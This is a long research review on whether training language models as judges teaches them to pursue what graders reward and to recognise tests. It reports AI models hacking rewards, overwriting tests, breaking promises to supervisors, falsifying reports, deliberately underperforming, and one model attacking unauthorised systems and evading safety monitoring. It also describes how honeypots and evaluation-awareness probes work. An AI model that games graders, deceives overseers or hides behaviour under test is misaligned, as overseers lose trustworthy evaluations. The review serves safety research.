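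A model that had adopted its graders' preferences would get scores that overstated its quality, even if it were unaware that it was gaming the grading.

LLaVA-Critic-R1 comes closest to a test, because its labels were preferences, some from people and some from GPT. The model saw an image, a question and two answers, and 90% of its reward depended on choosing the answer that the annotator had preferred. The other 10% was for reasoning before the verdict in a set format. To find out how much of the benefit came from the format, Wang and colleagues trained another copy on the format reward alone. That copy averaged 43.9 on image reasoning, against 42.1 for the original model and 45.8 for the model trained on the full reward. On perception it did slightly worse than the original. So most of the benefit came from the preference labels, and the researchers think the model learned from them to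 look at the image more carefully, since a judge has to notice when an answer describes something that isn't there.

That is again an improvement in correctness. Preference labels presumably contain some bias too, but the benchmarks mostly check whether answers are right, so they would miss it if the model drifted towards other things the annotators liked. The model's answers improved along with its judging for about 200 training steps, peaked at around step 350 and then began to get worse. The researchers suggest that the model may have begun to overfit. We would expect the same decline if it were starting to learn its annotators' quirks, so the decline alone can't distinguish this from ordinary overfitting.

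### From authorship to quality

A study of self-recognition gives a better idea of what happens when the label has nothing to do with quality. Some models can tell their own writing from other models' writing, so they may favour their own work when they act as judges. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to strengthen this ability in three models, then tested whether the training carried over to other formats, other kinds of text, and questions about quality.

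Much of what the models learned carried over to new formats and tasks. Accuracy generally rose even when a model was trained on pairs of texts and tested on single ones, or trained on texts inside a user's message and tested on texts that appeared as its own earlier replies. Training on one kind of task, such as summaries, usually helped with the others, though the effect on code was weaker and sometimes negative. When the models had to say which of two texts was better, the rate at which they chose their own also rose by a median of 25 percentage points, although no training example had asked about quality.

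The researchers then had the models rank answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses models as judges. After training on pairs of chatbot replies, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts had smaller effects (0.14 and 0.37). Results were weak and inconsistent when the models trained on texts that appeared as their own earlier replies, or on anything other than chatbot replies. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower in five of seven conditions.

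To check whether the training had only made the models more sensitive to style, the researchers taught GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's texts as its own. It then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, after learning to claim the texts of a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. Each model's preference shifted toward the author whose texts it had learned to claim, which greater sensitivity to style wouldn't explain.

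So plain SFT on authorship labels was enough to change the models' judgments of quality. The transfer may have been easy because models already tend to claim authorship of whatever text they think is better. Before any training, how often a model recognised its own text in a pair correlated closely with how often it preferred that text. Much as in Martin and Roger's monitors, training on one kind of judgment affected another. The researchers didn't test whether the training also changed how the models wrote.

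### Solving a problem and judging an answer to it

A model can't always use what it knows about solving a problem when it grades answers to that problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, gave several models problems to solve, and then pairs of answers to the same problems to compare. On problems that a model had solved correctly, it still picked the worse answer in 15 to 35% of cases, depending on the model.

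In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 and y = 7 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly, but as a judge it then approved an answer of 4 and criticised the answer of 10.

Models that are better at solving problems are usually better at judging answers, but this could just mean that some models are better at everything. It is weak evidence about how training one ability affects the other. That effect depends on which ability is trained, and training a model to answer does little for its judging. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, training in solving changed three models' accuracy as judges by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points, while training in judging raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. Wang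 and colleagues tested four vision models whose training had focused on reasoning about images, and all four were worse judges than the model they had started from.

Sun and colleagues narrowed the gap between solving and judging only when they trained the model to judge. Their base model misjudged 37.3% of the problems it could solve. Rewarding correct verdicts lowered this to 30.4%. When the model had to solve each problem before judging it, rewarding only the solution raised the figure to 44.5%, while rewarding both the solution and the verdict lowered it to 21.1%.

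The lopsidedness may arise because judging an answer often involves solving the problem, whereas a model can solve a problem without looking at anyone else's answer. Training on verdicts would then include some practice at solving, which would carry over to the model's own work. If so, there should be less transfer when judging involves no solving, such as deciding which of two essays has the nicer tone. That would reassure anyone worried about gaming, since a score is easiest to raise without improving the answer when it depends on taste. No experiment here tests this prediction.

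### Whether a model can say what the labels reward

Judge training could also affect a model's answers through knowledge the model can state. If a model can say what its grader rewards, it can follow that description when it writes. In an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that closely resembles the scoring example, GPT-4o could partly report the weights behind its shopping choices.

A little practice made the model's reports much more accurate. The researchers showed it the true weights for 50 of the 100 imaginary agents and then asked about the other 50. The correlation between its reports and the weights it was using rose from 0.54 to 0.74, and for the smaller GPT-4o mini it rose from 0.50 to 0.75. The practice also helped with preferences that the researchers had never trained into the models, where GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The researchers say people do about as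 well, and that the highest correlation anyone has observed is 0.80. Many developers train judges to explain their scores, which might similarly enable the judges to describe criteria that nobody meant to teach them.

Reporting a weight is different from using it to write. One of the imaginary agents was Macbeth, shopping for a flat. Premise 2 would require the model to write an advertisement for a flat that Macbeth would choose, and nobody asked it to do that.

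The training also clearly failed for some models. When Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models, the reports from those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with the models' own choices, and the researchers don't know why. In the Gemma 4 family, only the 31-billion-parameter model learned to report its weights well.

The failures might partly reflect how the researchers asked, since their models had to give the weights without reasoning first. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason, its reports stayed fairly accurate even at the stage of training where its immediate reports had been poor. They tried this only once, with one model. Still, a judge that can't name its criteria immediately may be able to work them out, perhaps by imagining a few choices and looking for the pattern.

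An older study rules out the possibility that such failures are really accurate descriptions of unexpected rules the models followed. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and some smaller models to state the rule behind a set of labelled examples. The researchers read hundreds of these statements by hand and found that whenever a model missed the expected rule, the rule it gave instead was inconsistent with the examples.

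Models do better when they can see the labelled examples while they look for the rule. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), a model graded a batch of student essays, compared its scores with those of human graders, and rewrote its rubric to reduce the differences. It did this ten times, without any change to its weights. The first rubric could be as simple as an instruction to rate the essay from 1 to 6. On one set of essays, this process raised agreement with the human graders from 0.17 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.26 for the detailed official rubric written by experts.

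The method was less reliable on a second set of essays, where it helped only two of the five models. Starting from the official rubric made agreement on this set slightly worse, at 0.56 instead of 0.58. But where the method worked, 200 graded essays were enough for a model to write down much of what the human graders were looking for. The new rubrics included explicit rules about which score to give when an essay has a certain feature, and such rules are as useful for writing an essay as for grading one.

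## Whether knowing what graders reward makes a model pursue it

The models in Harada and colleagues' experiment wrote down their graders' rules, and a model that can do that could also write essays to fit them. Whether it would, as premise 3 requires, depends on its disposition. Nobody seems to have measured this in a trained judge. Researchers have instead taught models about graders through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers so that it comes to believe their claims. They then check whether the model's behaviour changes.

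### What documents leave out

Invented documents let the researcher decide exactly what the model learns. But training on them differs from training a judge in several ways that affect how far the results apply to judges.

Experiments that teach a model about graders through documents may exaggerate what a judge would do with its knowledge. A document might state that OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to a certain style, whereas a judge learns its standard from verdicts and may be unable to put it into words. Documents can also tell the model that the grader scores models like itself. A judge that has learned to prefer long answers has no particular reason to think that a grader with the same preference will score its own work. The format probably matters too. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 post by researchers who use document training, cites a finding that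 documents taught a model its constitution (a statement of the values it should have) better than chat data did, and judge training examples look more like chat data.

Experiments that train models on documents may, in one respect, understate how much evaluator training leads a model to pursue what graders reward. A judge trained with RL earns reward by predicting a grader's verdicts thousands of times, so it gets practice in working out what a grader thinks in order to get a reward, which reading documents doesn't provide.

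The method also has drawbacks. With too little training, models could answer a direct question about what the grader rewarded but didn't think of it while working on a task. With too much, they began producing text in the style of the training documents. The training may also undo some of a model's safety training, so any bad behaviour afterwards might not come from the new belief. Sometimes the model also learns the wrong belief. The same researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developer would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark. In some runs, the model concluded that this had already happened and deliberately did badly because it believed it was no longer capable of doing well.

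If training a model on documents about what graders reward doesn't change its behavior, the model may have learned the belief but not retrieved it. If its behavior does change, the change may be a side effect of the training. Comparing models trained on two sets of documents that differ only in their claims deals with much of the second problem, but not the first.

### Documents about a model that cheats

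An early experiment of this kind, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, came from Anthropic in January 2025. Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. In the first, Claude cares about maximising reward above all else and hacks whenever it can, and Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. In the second, Claude always follows the user's intent and never hacks, and the environments are secure. Neither set contains an example of a hack, and words related to reward hacking are about equally common in both.

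The researchers took pretrained models of several sizes, plus a separate pretrained model from Anthropic's Haiku line, and trained them on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks with some temptation to cheat. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, and a review counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. A classifier also checked the models' private reasoning for signs that they were trying to maximise reward.

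| | Before | After "Claude hacks" documents | After "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model: hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The pattern did not hold for every model. The first set did not raise hacking in one of the larger models, and the researchers don't know why. The second set did not lower it in a small model that often did not stay on task.

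Both sets taught the models a good deal about reward hacking, but in the largest model hacking went down with one of them, so knowing about reward hacking isn't enough to cause it. A model can also think about reward more often and still cheat less. Reasoning about reward went up with both sets, probably because the second includes the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

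The increase under the first set is harder to interpret because the two sets make different claims about both the environments and Claude. A model that has repeatedly read that Claude always hacks might be acting like the Claude in the documents, without caring about reward. Judge training data doesn't normally describe the judge's own character. The rise from 4.7% to 9.1% is therefore not a good estimate of the effect of knowledge about graders alone.

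To check how long the effects lasted, Hu and colleagues first gave the Haiku models a minimal round of RL that rewarded only correctly formatted answers, and the effects largely remained. In a programming test with a known security hole, the model trained on text about a hacking Claude tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set of texts. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and the other models never did.

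More realistic post-training removed most of this. The researchers tried supervised training on conversations and, separately, RL for being helpful, honest and harmless. Both brought test overwriting down to zero or close to it. The extra deception disappeared too, except that after one version of the RL, deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. The subtler effects were more persistent:

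- Models that had read about a hacking Claude still hacked slightly more after every version of post-training, though some of these differences may be noise.
- Models that had read about an honest Claude still hacked less after RL, but not after supervised training.
- Political sycophancy, meaning telling users what fits their politics, still differed in most versions, but not after supervised training on Anthropic's production data.

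RL may have removed less because it trains the model on its own outputs, while supervised training uses outputs from other sources. A production pipeline uses both in sequence and would probably remove more than either did here.

Another experiment suggests that the knowledge can stay dormant. The researchers took models in which supervised training had already made reasoning about reward rare, then applied RL with a grader that accepted hacks as well as honest solutions. All the models began to hack more, including those that had never been trained on the documents. But the models trained on documents about a Claude that hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the rest.

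### Fifty-two flaws in a reward model

Those documents contained only general claims about reward. A judge would learn particulars, such as which features of an answer earn undeserved points. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used that kind of knowledge. A model organism is a model that researchers have given some trait in order to study it. This one was trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it does so, so that others can practise uncovering the behaviour.

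The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish, and lower marks to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor.

After this stage, the model could name the biases when an automated questioner pressed it. It could also exploit them, as the researchers saw when they collected answers for the next stage. For some answers, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and started its reasoning with a plan to use the biases. For others they did neither, and the model exploited the biases less but still exploited some of them. The documents alone seem to have affected its behaviour somewhat, although a few of the biases may match things it would have done anyway.

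In the next stage, preference training, the researchers gave each answer to a prompt a reward equal to the number of relevant biases it exploited. They trained the model to prefer the two highest-reward answers to the two lowest. They held five biases out of this stage and removed any data in which a classifier found one of the five to be relevant.

Exploitation increased for the biases in the training data, as expected, and also for the five that the researchers had held out. The model had only read about those five and had never earned reward for exploiting them. If models generally behave this way, a former judge that earned reward for exploiting a few of its graders' weaknesses might start exploiting others it knew about.

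However, the researchers set out to create this disposition. The reward was a count of exploited biases, and many of the preferred answers came from a model instructed to maximise its score. An ordinary developer who trains a policy on a judge's grades rewards good answers as well as whatever the judge mistakenly favours. The experiment shows that a model can use knowledge of what graders reward to game them when training strongly rewards doing so, but not how often this would happen by accident.

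The carry-over also depended on the training method. When the researchers replaced preference training with SFT on the high-reward answers, the model exploited the trained biases more than it had after the documents alone, but the held-out ones less. They suspect their filter missed some answers where a held-out bias was relevant but the model hadn't exploited it. By imitating these answers, the model would learn not to exploit that bias. Preference training is less vulnerable because it learns from the difference between two answers, and often neither exploits the held-out bias.

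It isn't clear whether the model had learned to please reward models in general or just to use what it knew about these ones. To test this, Sheshadri and colleagues showed it several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, and then asked about one of the other articles. The model adopted the preference only slightly more often when it belonged to a reward model than when it belonged to someone else, such as an academic reviewer, and the margins of error largely overlapped. However, they also found one activation pattern that appeared both when the model exploited quite different biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests a shared mechanism, but the same pattern also responds to chemistry terms, so it isn't specific to reward.

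### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Neither experiment shows that a model does something *because* a grader rewards it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, set out to show this. Their documents describe only what various parties prefer, not how models respond, so a model can't simply copy behaviour it has read about.

They began with documents about one party's preference at a time, and ran into the problem of belief transfer. To test the method, they had trained some models to please a particular party. Each of these models changed its behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents were about. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European law that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and started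 using list comprehensions.

The solution was to put two parties in conflict. The researchers train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers some feature f and another party, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. They train a second copy on the reverse. The grader gap is

gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, developer wants f)

where R is the share of a copy's outputs that contain f. If 70% of the first copy's programs use list comprehensions and 40% of the second copy's do, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies followed the developer, the gap would be negative. If the documents merely made the model think about list comprehensions more, both shares would rise and the gap would stay roughly the same.

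A feature that already appears in nearly every output can't become much more common, so the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each R with ln(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 70% is 0.85, and a rise from 95% to 99% is 1.65.

Stating the two preferences in the prompt would be much easier. But in some of the researchers' transcripts, models that read about such a conflict in the prompt recognised it as a test and sided with the user because they expected evaluators to reward that. A model that pursues only what its grader rewards could therefore look completely loyal to users in such a test.

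To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On list comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the user by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader. That seems plausible, since training did move this version closer to the user than the original was. However, a slight bias towards the grader in the documents would produce much the same result.

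They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks to cheat by editing the tests. For the gpt-oss-120b version, the average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the Kimi K2.5 version, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had independently judged that the Kimi model learned to cheat less thoroughly. The documents were about coding style and didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain the larger gaps. Rewarding a model for one kind of cheating apparently made it generally more responsive to what its grader rewards.

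### The same documents after more reinforcement learning

The most informative results for premise 3 come from applying this method to o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI had saved copies of o3 at four points during an RL run meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 versions of each copy, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. They tested these versions on 14 sets of coding tasks.

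The grader gap grew from the earliest copy to the latest, whether the rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as the user against the leadership, the gap changed much less. Two of the 14 sets, one with short Python tasks and one in which the model makes a promise, showed a clear increase against all three rivals. Two others, one with ethical dilemmas and one with longer programming exercises, gave mixed results. The model's metagaming, or reasoning about oversight, also increased over the same RL run.

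All four copies trained on the same documents, so the difference must come from something the RL had changed. The full paper, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, examines many possible explanations for the increase and finds that none explains it well. Two of these are that the later copies absorbed the documents better, and that they reasoned for longer and so had more chances to remember them.

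The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set described the reverse. The model broke its promise in the following share of runs:

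| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late copy recalled that the leadership considered any broken promise a serious failure. It then reasoned that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise. The same pattern appeared in a second task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

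The late copy had already been breaking its promise at about the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion didn't make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, and made it more honest. A judge trained to punish dishonesty might similarly become more honest in its own answers. But that honesty would depend on its belief about the grader, and might not last if it decided that nobody was checking.

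This evidence comes from a single RL run on one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The model also had no safety training, unlike the one OpenAI released. The experiment still separates knowledge from disposition better than the others do, because each copy received the same information about its grader and the one with more RL made much more use of it. The same should probably apply to knowledge from judge training. That knowledge might matter little in a model with only light RL, and quite a lot in models like the specialists behind DeepSeek-V4, which have RL on both their answers and their evaluations.

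### A model rewarded for cheating at scale

In August 2026 Anthropic described what happens when RL rewards cheating on a large scale. It trained a large Opus-class model on 80 production environments it knew were hackable. Anthropic considers this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had put little effort into preventing reward hacking.

The model, which Anthropic calls Hacker-Opus, learned to hack its training tasks and then behaved much worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it attacked systems it had no permission to touch, in one case to get an answer key. The copy it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

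Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader, or where misconduct wouldn't have earned a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the task at hand. Ordinary behavioural tests of alignment therefore made it look much better than it was. These tests lacked the kind of incentive that triggers its bad behaviour, so it could do well on them without recognising them or deceiving anyone. Real audits have had a similar problem. In its alignment assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a security challenge with no permitted solution.

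Models have also shown an interest in scoring outside such deliberate experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

Hacker-Opus became a reward-seeker through RL alone, without training as a judge or on invented documents about graders, so judge training is not necessary for reward-seeking. The argument depends on whether judge training would make reward-seeking start sooner or go further.

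### How knowledge could turn into a motive

One account of reward-seeking gives knowledge an important role. It borrows the idea of demand characteristics from psychology, where people in an experiment often guess what it is about and, knowingly or not, behave accordingly. A volunteer playing a guard in a prison study might act cruelly because the researchers seem pleased when he does.

On this account, a language model learns from pretraining that developers train and test models, and roughly what they look for. This knowledge alone doesn't make it want reward, just as reading that a brain chemical reinforces behaviour doesn't make a person want the chemical. But during RL, the model sometimes notices that a task looks like an evaluation and considers what the evaluator is looking for. When the grading is imperfect, attempts that include this reasoning score slightly better than attempts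 that just do the task, so RL makes the reasoning more common. The model ends up reasoning about graders all the time, even though it had no prior goal that this would serve and its training didn't malfunction.

A rough calculation shows what extra knowledge could do here. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its grader. Suppose these attempts score better by enough that each stage of RL multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e, or about 2.7. The number of stages until half of all attempts involve such reasoning is then

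n = ln((1 − p) / p)

Hu and colleagues' largest model reasoned about reward in 0.5% of cases before it read any documents (n = 5.3), 7.3% after it read documents about a hacking Claude (n = 2.5), and 2.2% after it read documents about an honest Claude (n = 3.8). So knowledge could speed up the process considerably, even knowledge that made the model behave better at first. But if reasoning about the grader brings no advantage, the odds of it don't grow, whatever the starting point. The assumption of a constant multiplier is crude, and nobody has measured the multiplier's real size.

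*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a mathematical toy model of the same process, adds the variety of training tasks. In that model, greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick such as skipping the difficult tests works only in some environments, whereas thinking about what the grader wants can help in nearly all of them. When reward-seeking reasoning is rarer at the start, it takes more variety for it to win out, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. That means the variety needed is roughly

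D = c · p^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants. If k were 1, a model that started with half as much reasoning about graders would need twice as much variety before that reasoning took over. On this view, keeping a model ignorant of graders would delay reward-seeking but not prevent it, since developers keep adding to the variety of their training tasks.

The demand-characteristics account was proposed as an alternative to a more worrying reading of the same o3 run, that the model was scheming. A scheming model has goals of its own and behaves well during training to protect them. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the early and late copies in an earlier project on scheming. The late copy speculated at length about what an evaluation might reward, tried to remember similar evaluations and searched for grading scripts. According to the demand-characteristics account, none of this requires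 a hidden goal, and in the transcripts the model's reasoning generally doesn't mention any purpose beyond the score.

The absence of a stated goal is fairly weak evidence, because a model might write about its grader without giving a reason for trying to please it. A search for the grading script also fits both readings. The readings predict different behavior when a task has no sign of an evaluation, or when researchers convincingly tell the model that nobody is grading. A schemer should still pursue its goals, while a model that has only picked up a habit of guessing what evaluators want should mostly stop guessing. Hacker-Opus, which looked aligned when there was no clear grader, fits the second prediction better. But it is a different model with different training, and a patient schemer might also behave well when it had nothing to gain.

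The grader gap can't settle this either, because a model would follow its grader's preferences whether it valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes instead changing the model's belief about whether graders have any power over the long-run goals it might have. A model that pleases graders strategically should lose interest in those it believes lack this power, unlike a model that simply wants approval. According to the post, the second kind better describes current models. Other motives may also look similar. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward on the current task, and argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

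Any of these motives could inflate a model's scores, so premise 3 doesn't depend on which one a model has. The motive matters more for whether a developer can train the behaviour away. A strategic model might respond to alignment training by updating its beliefs about its overseers while keeping its goals. A model that just wants approval might learn that graders check for honesty on one kind of task and for something else on another, and behave accordingly. Training it to be honest on the first kind would then do little to make it honest on the second. A former judge would presumably be better than most models at telling such tasks apart, because it was trained to apply different criteria to different kinds of work.

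## Whether grading could teach a model to recognise tests

Telling tasks apart includes telling a test from real work. Judge training could help a model do this only if the model learns from grading what tests look like (premise 1) and then notices when a test it is taking looks like the ones it graded (premise 2).

Judges of safety behaviour see a lot of tests. Many are honeypots, invented situations that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's 2025 report on how it tested that model before release, describes one in which the model works for a business that will replace it unless quarterly revenue reaches $12 million. Revenue stands at $11.8 million, the model could record some group bookings early, and nobody will audit changes made during an upcoming maintenance window. A judge trained on such transcripts would read the whole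 scenario, along with a label for whether the model falsified the records. After a few thousand of them, it would almost certainly learn that threats of replacement tend to appear in scenarios where nobody audits the model's actions.

The labels don't mark anything as a test, but training could still reward the judge for recognising tests. Suppose half of its training transcripts are tests and half are ordinary conversations, and models misbehave in 30% of the tests and 0.1% of the conversations. If the judge can't tell the two apart, its best prediction before considering what the model did is about a 15% chance of misconduct for every transcript, which gives an average loss of 0.42. If it can, it predicts 30% for tests and 0.1% for conversations, and the loss falls to 0.31. This advantage shrinks as the judge gets better at detecting the misconduct itself.

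Some grading work is even closer to recognising tests. Anthropic tests its models with an automated auditor, a model that invents scenarios and plays them out. These were sometimes unrealistic, so Claude Opus 4.1 checked each of the auditor's messages and rejected any that gave away the test. This lowered Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised its misaligned behaviour by about 5%. Opus 4.1 worked from a prompt, so its weights didn't change. A developer that trained a model for this job would be teaching it which features give a test away.

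There are also reasons to expect a judge to learn little about recognising tests. It reads the transcript as an outsider, usually once it is complete, and its prompt contains grading instructions, so it never has to work out whether a test is going on. A model under test sees only the conversation so far and has to decide what to do next. A judge that also reads real traffic will see real people make strange and alarming requests, which is a reason not to assume that every strange request is a test.

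### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way researchers measure whether a model can recognise tests is to show it a transcript, or stop it after a task, and ask whether the interaction was a test. This doesn't show whether the model would have considered the possibility without being asked.

Researchers can also have another model search the reasoning for remarks about being tested. Developers mostly report how often it finds them, a measure known as verbalised or stated awareness. This measure misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, and even written signs can be hard to find. During reinforcement learning, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was checking its work, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice this.

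How often a model mentions being tested without prompting can be a poor guide to how well it recognises tests when asked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an early copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought up being tested 16.6% of the time without prompting, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when asked to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that recognition when asked rose from 12.5% in Opus 4.5 to 45.5% in Opus 4.6. Unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on their own would have suggested that the newer model was less aware.

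Probes don't depend on what the model writes. A common recipe starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a real user or an evaluator, and computes

v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where n is the number of pairs, aᵢ⁺ is the model's activation at the end of the real-user version of pair i, and aᵢ⁻ is its activation at the end of the evaluator version. The score of a new prompt is how far its activation points along v, with lower scores meaning more test-like. A probe can show that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. The probe may also be responding to features of format that happen to go with tests.

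The claim that awareness grows with model size is based on probes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied them to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported a power law. An increase with size is plausible, but the power law looks doubtful. The researchers measured how far the best layer's AUC was from 0.5, the value for guessing, in either direction, so a probe that consistently misclassified tests as real use counted as much as one that classified them correctly. Larger models also have more layers from which to choose the best. The main analysis left out the Qwen models, whose awareness did not rise with size, and later measurements at more sizes within single families didn't show a smooth increase either.

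Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, checked whether probes for evaluation awareness agree with what models say. They built probes from 16 pairs of prompts for each of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, every probe distinguished prompts in MASK, an honesty test, from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. But the models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 scored 3,000 outputs from each model for signs of awareness, from 0 to 3, and gave at least 93.9% of them a 0.

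On individual prompts the two measures were almost unrelated. The rank correlation between them never reached 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better than the probe. But the researchers also tried steering, which meant pushing the activations towards the test end of the probe while the model was writing. This raised the average awareness score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter one. So the probe's direction is related to talking about tests, but it doesn't predict when a model will mention them. Part of the steering effect may come simply from introducing the idea of an evaluator, since the direction comes from prompts that mention one.

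### More remarks about tests without training on them

The reinforcement learning run in which o3's grader gap grew is also the best evidence on where stated awareness comes from. The training aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment environments. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while on capability tests it stayed at zero. Metagaming, a broader category, rose on both.

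OpenAI counted only remarks about alignment tests, and such a remark would have been wrong on an engineering task, so the count of zero is less surprising than it may look. It does rule out that the model had begun to call everything an alignment test.

Metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, the model learned that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over the run. There was no such increase in a variant where the model was just as clearly in an evaluation but scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment.

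The model's vocabulary suggests that some of its ideas about tests came from text. Across five alignment tests, it used the word "Redwood" (probably a reference to Redwood Research) more often than "OpenAI", and applied it to almost anything involving deception or evaluation. A judge that graded alignment tests would add to associations it already had from pretraining.

Later training, including safety training, had very different effects from test to test. Between the end of the capability run and the released o3, OpenAI measured these changes:

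- With an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs.
- In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- In a test that pushes the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model in the log test learned to be honest for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Metagaming also occurs in real use, in roughly 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was deployed.

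### What Anthropic took out of training

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more direct exposure to tests than o3 did. One of Anthropic's honeypot sets closely resembled scenarios it had used to train the model. In about 13% of the automated auditor's transcripts, the model refused or pointed out that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic didn't have a complete explanation but expected that this was connected to the model's harmlessness training, which the company had expanded to cover behaviour similar to some of what the tests examined.

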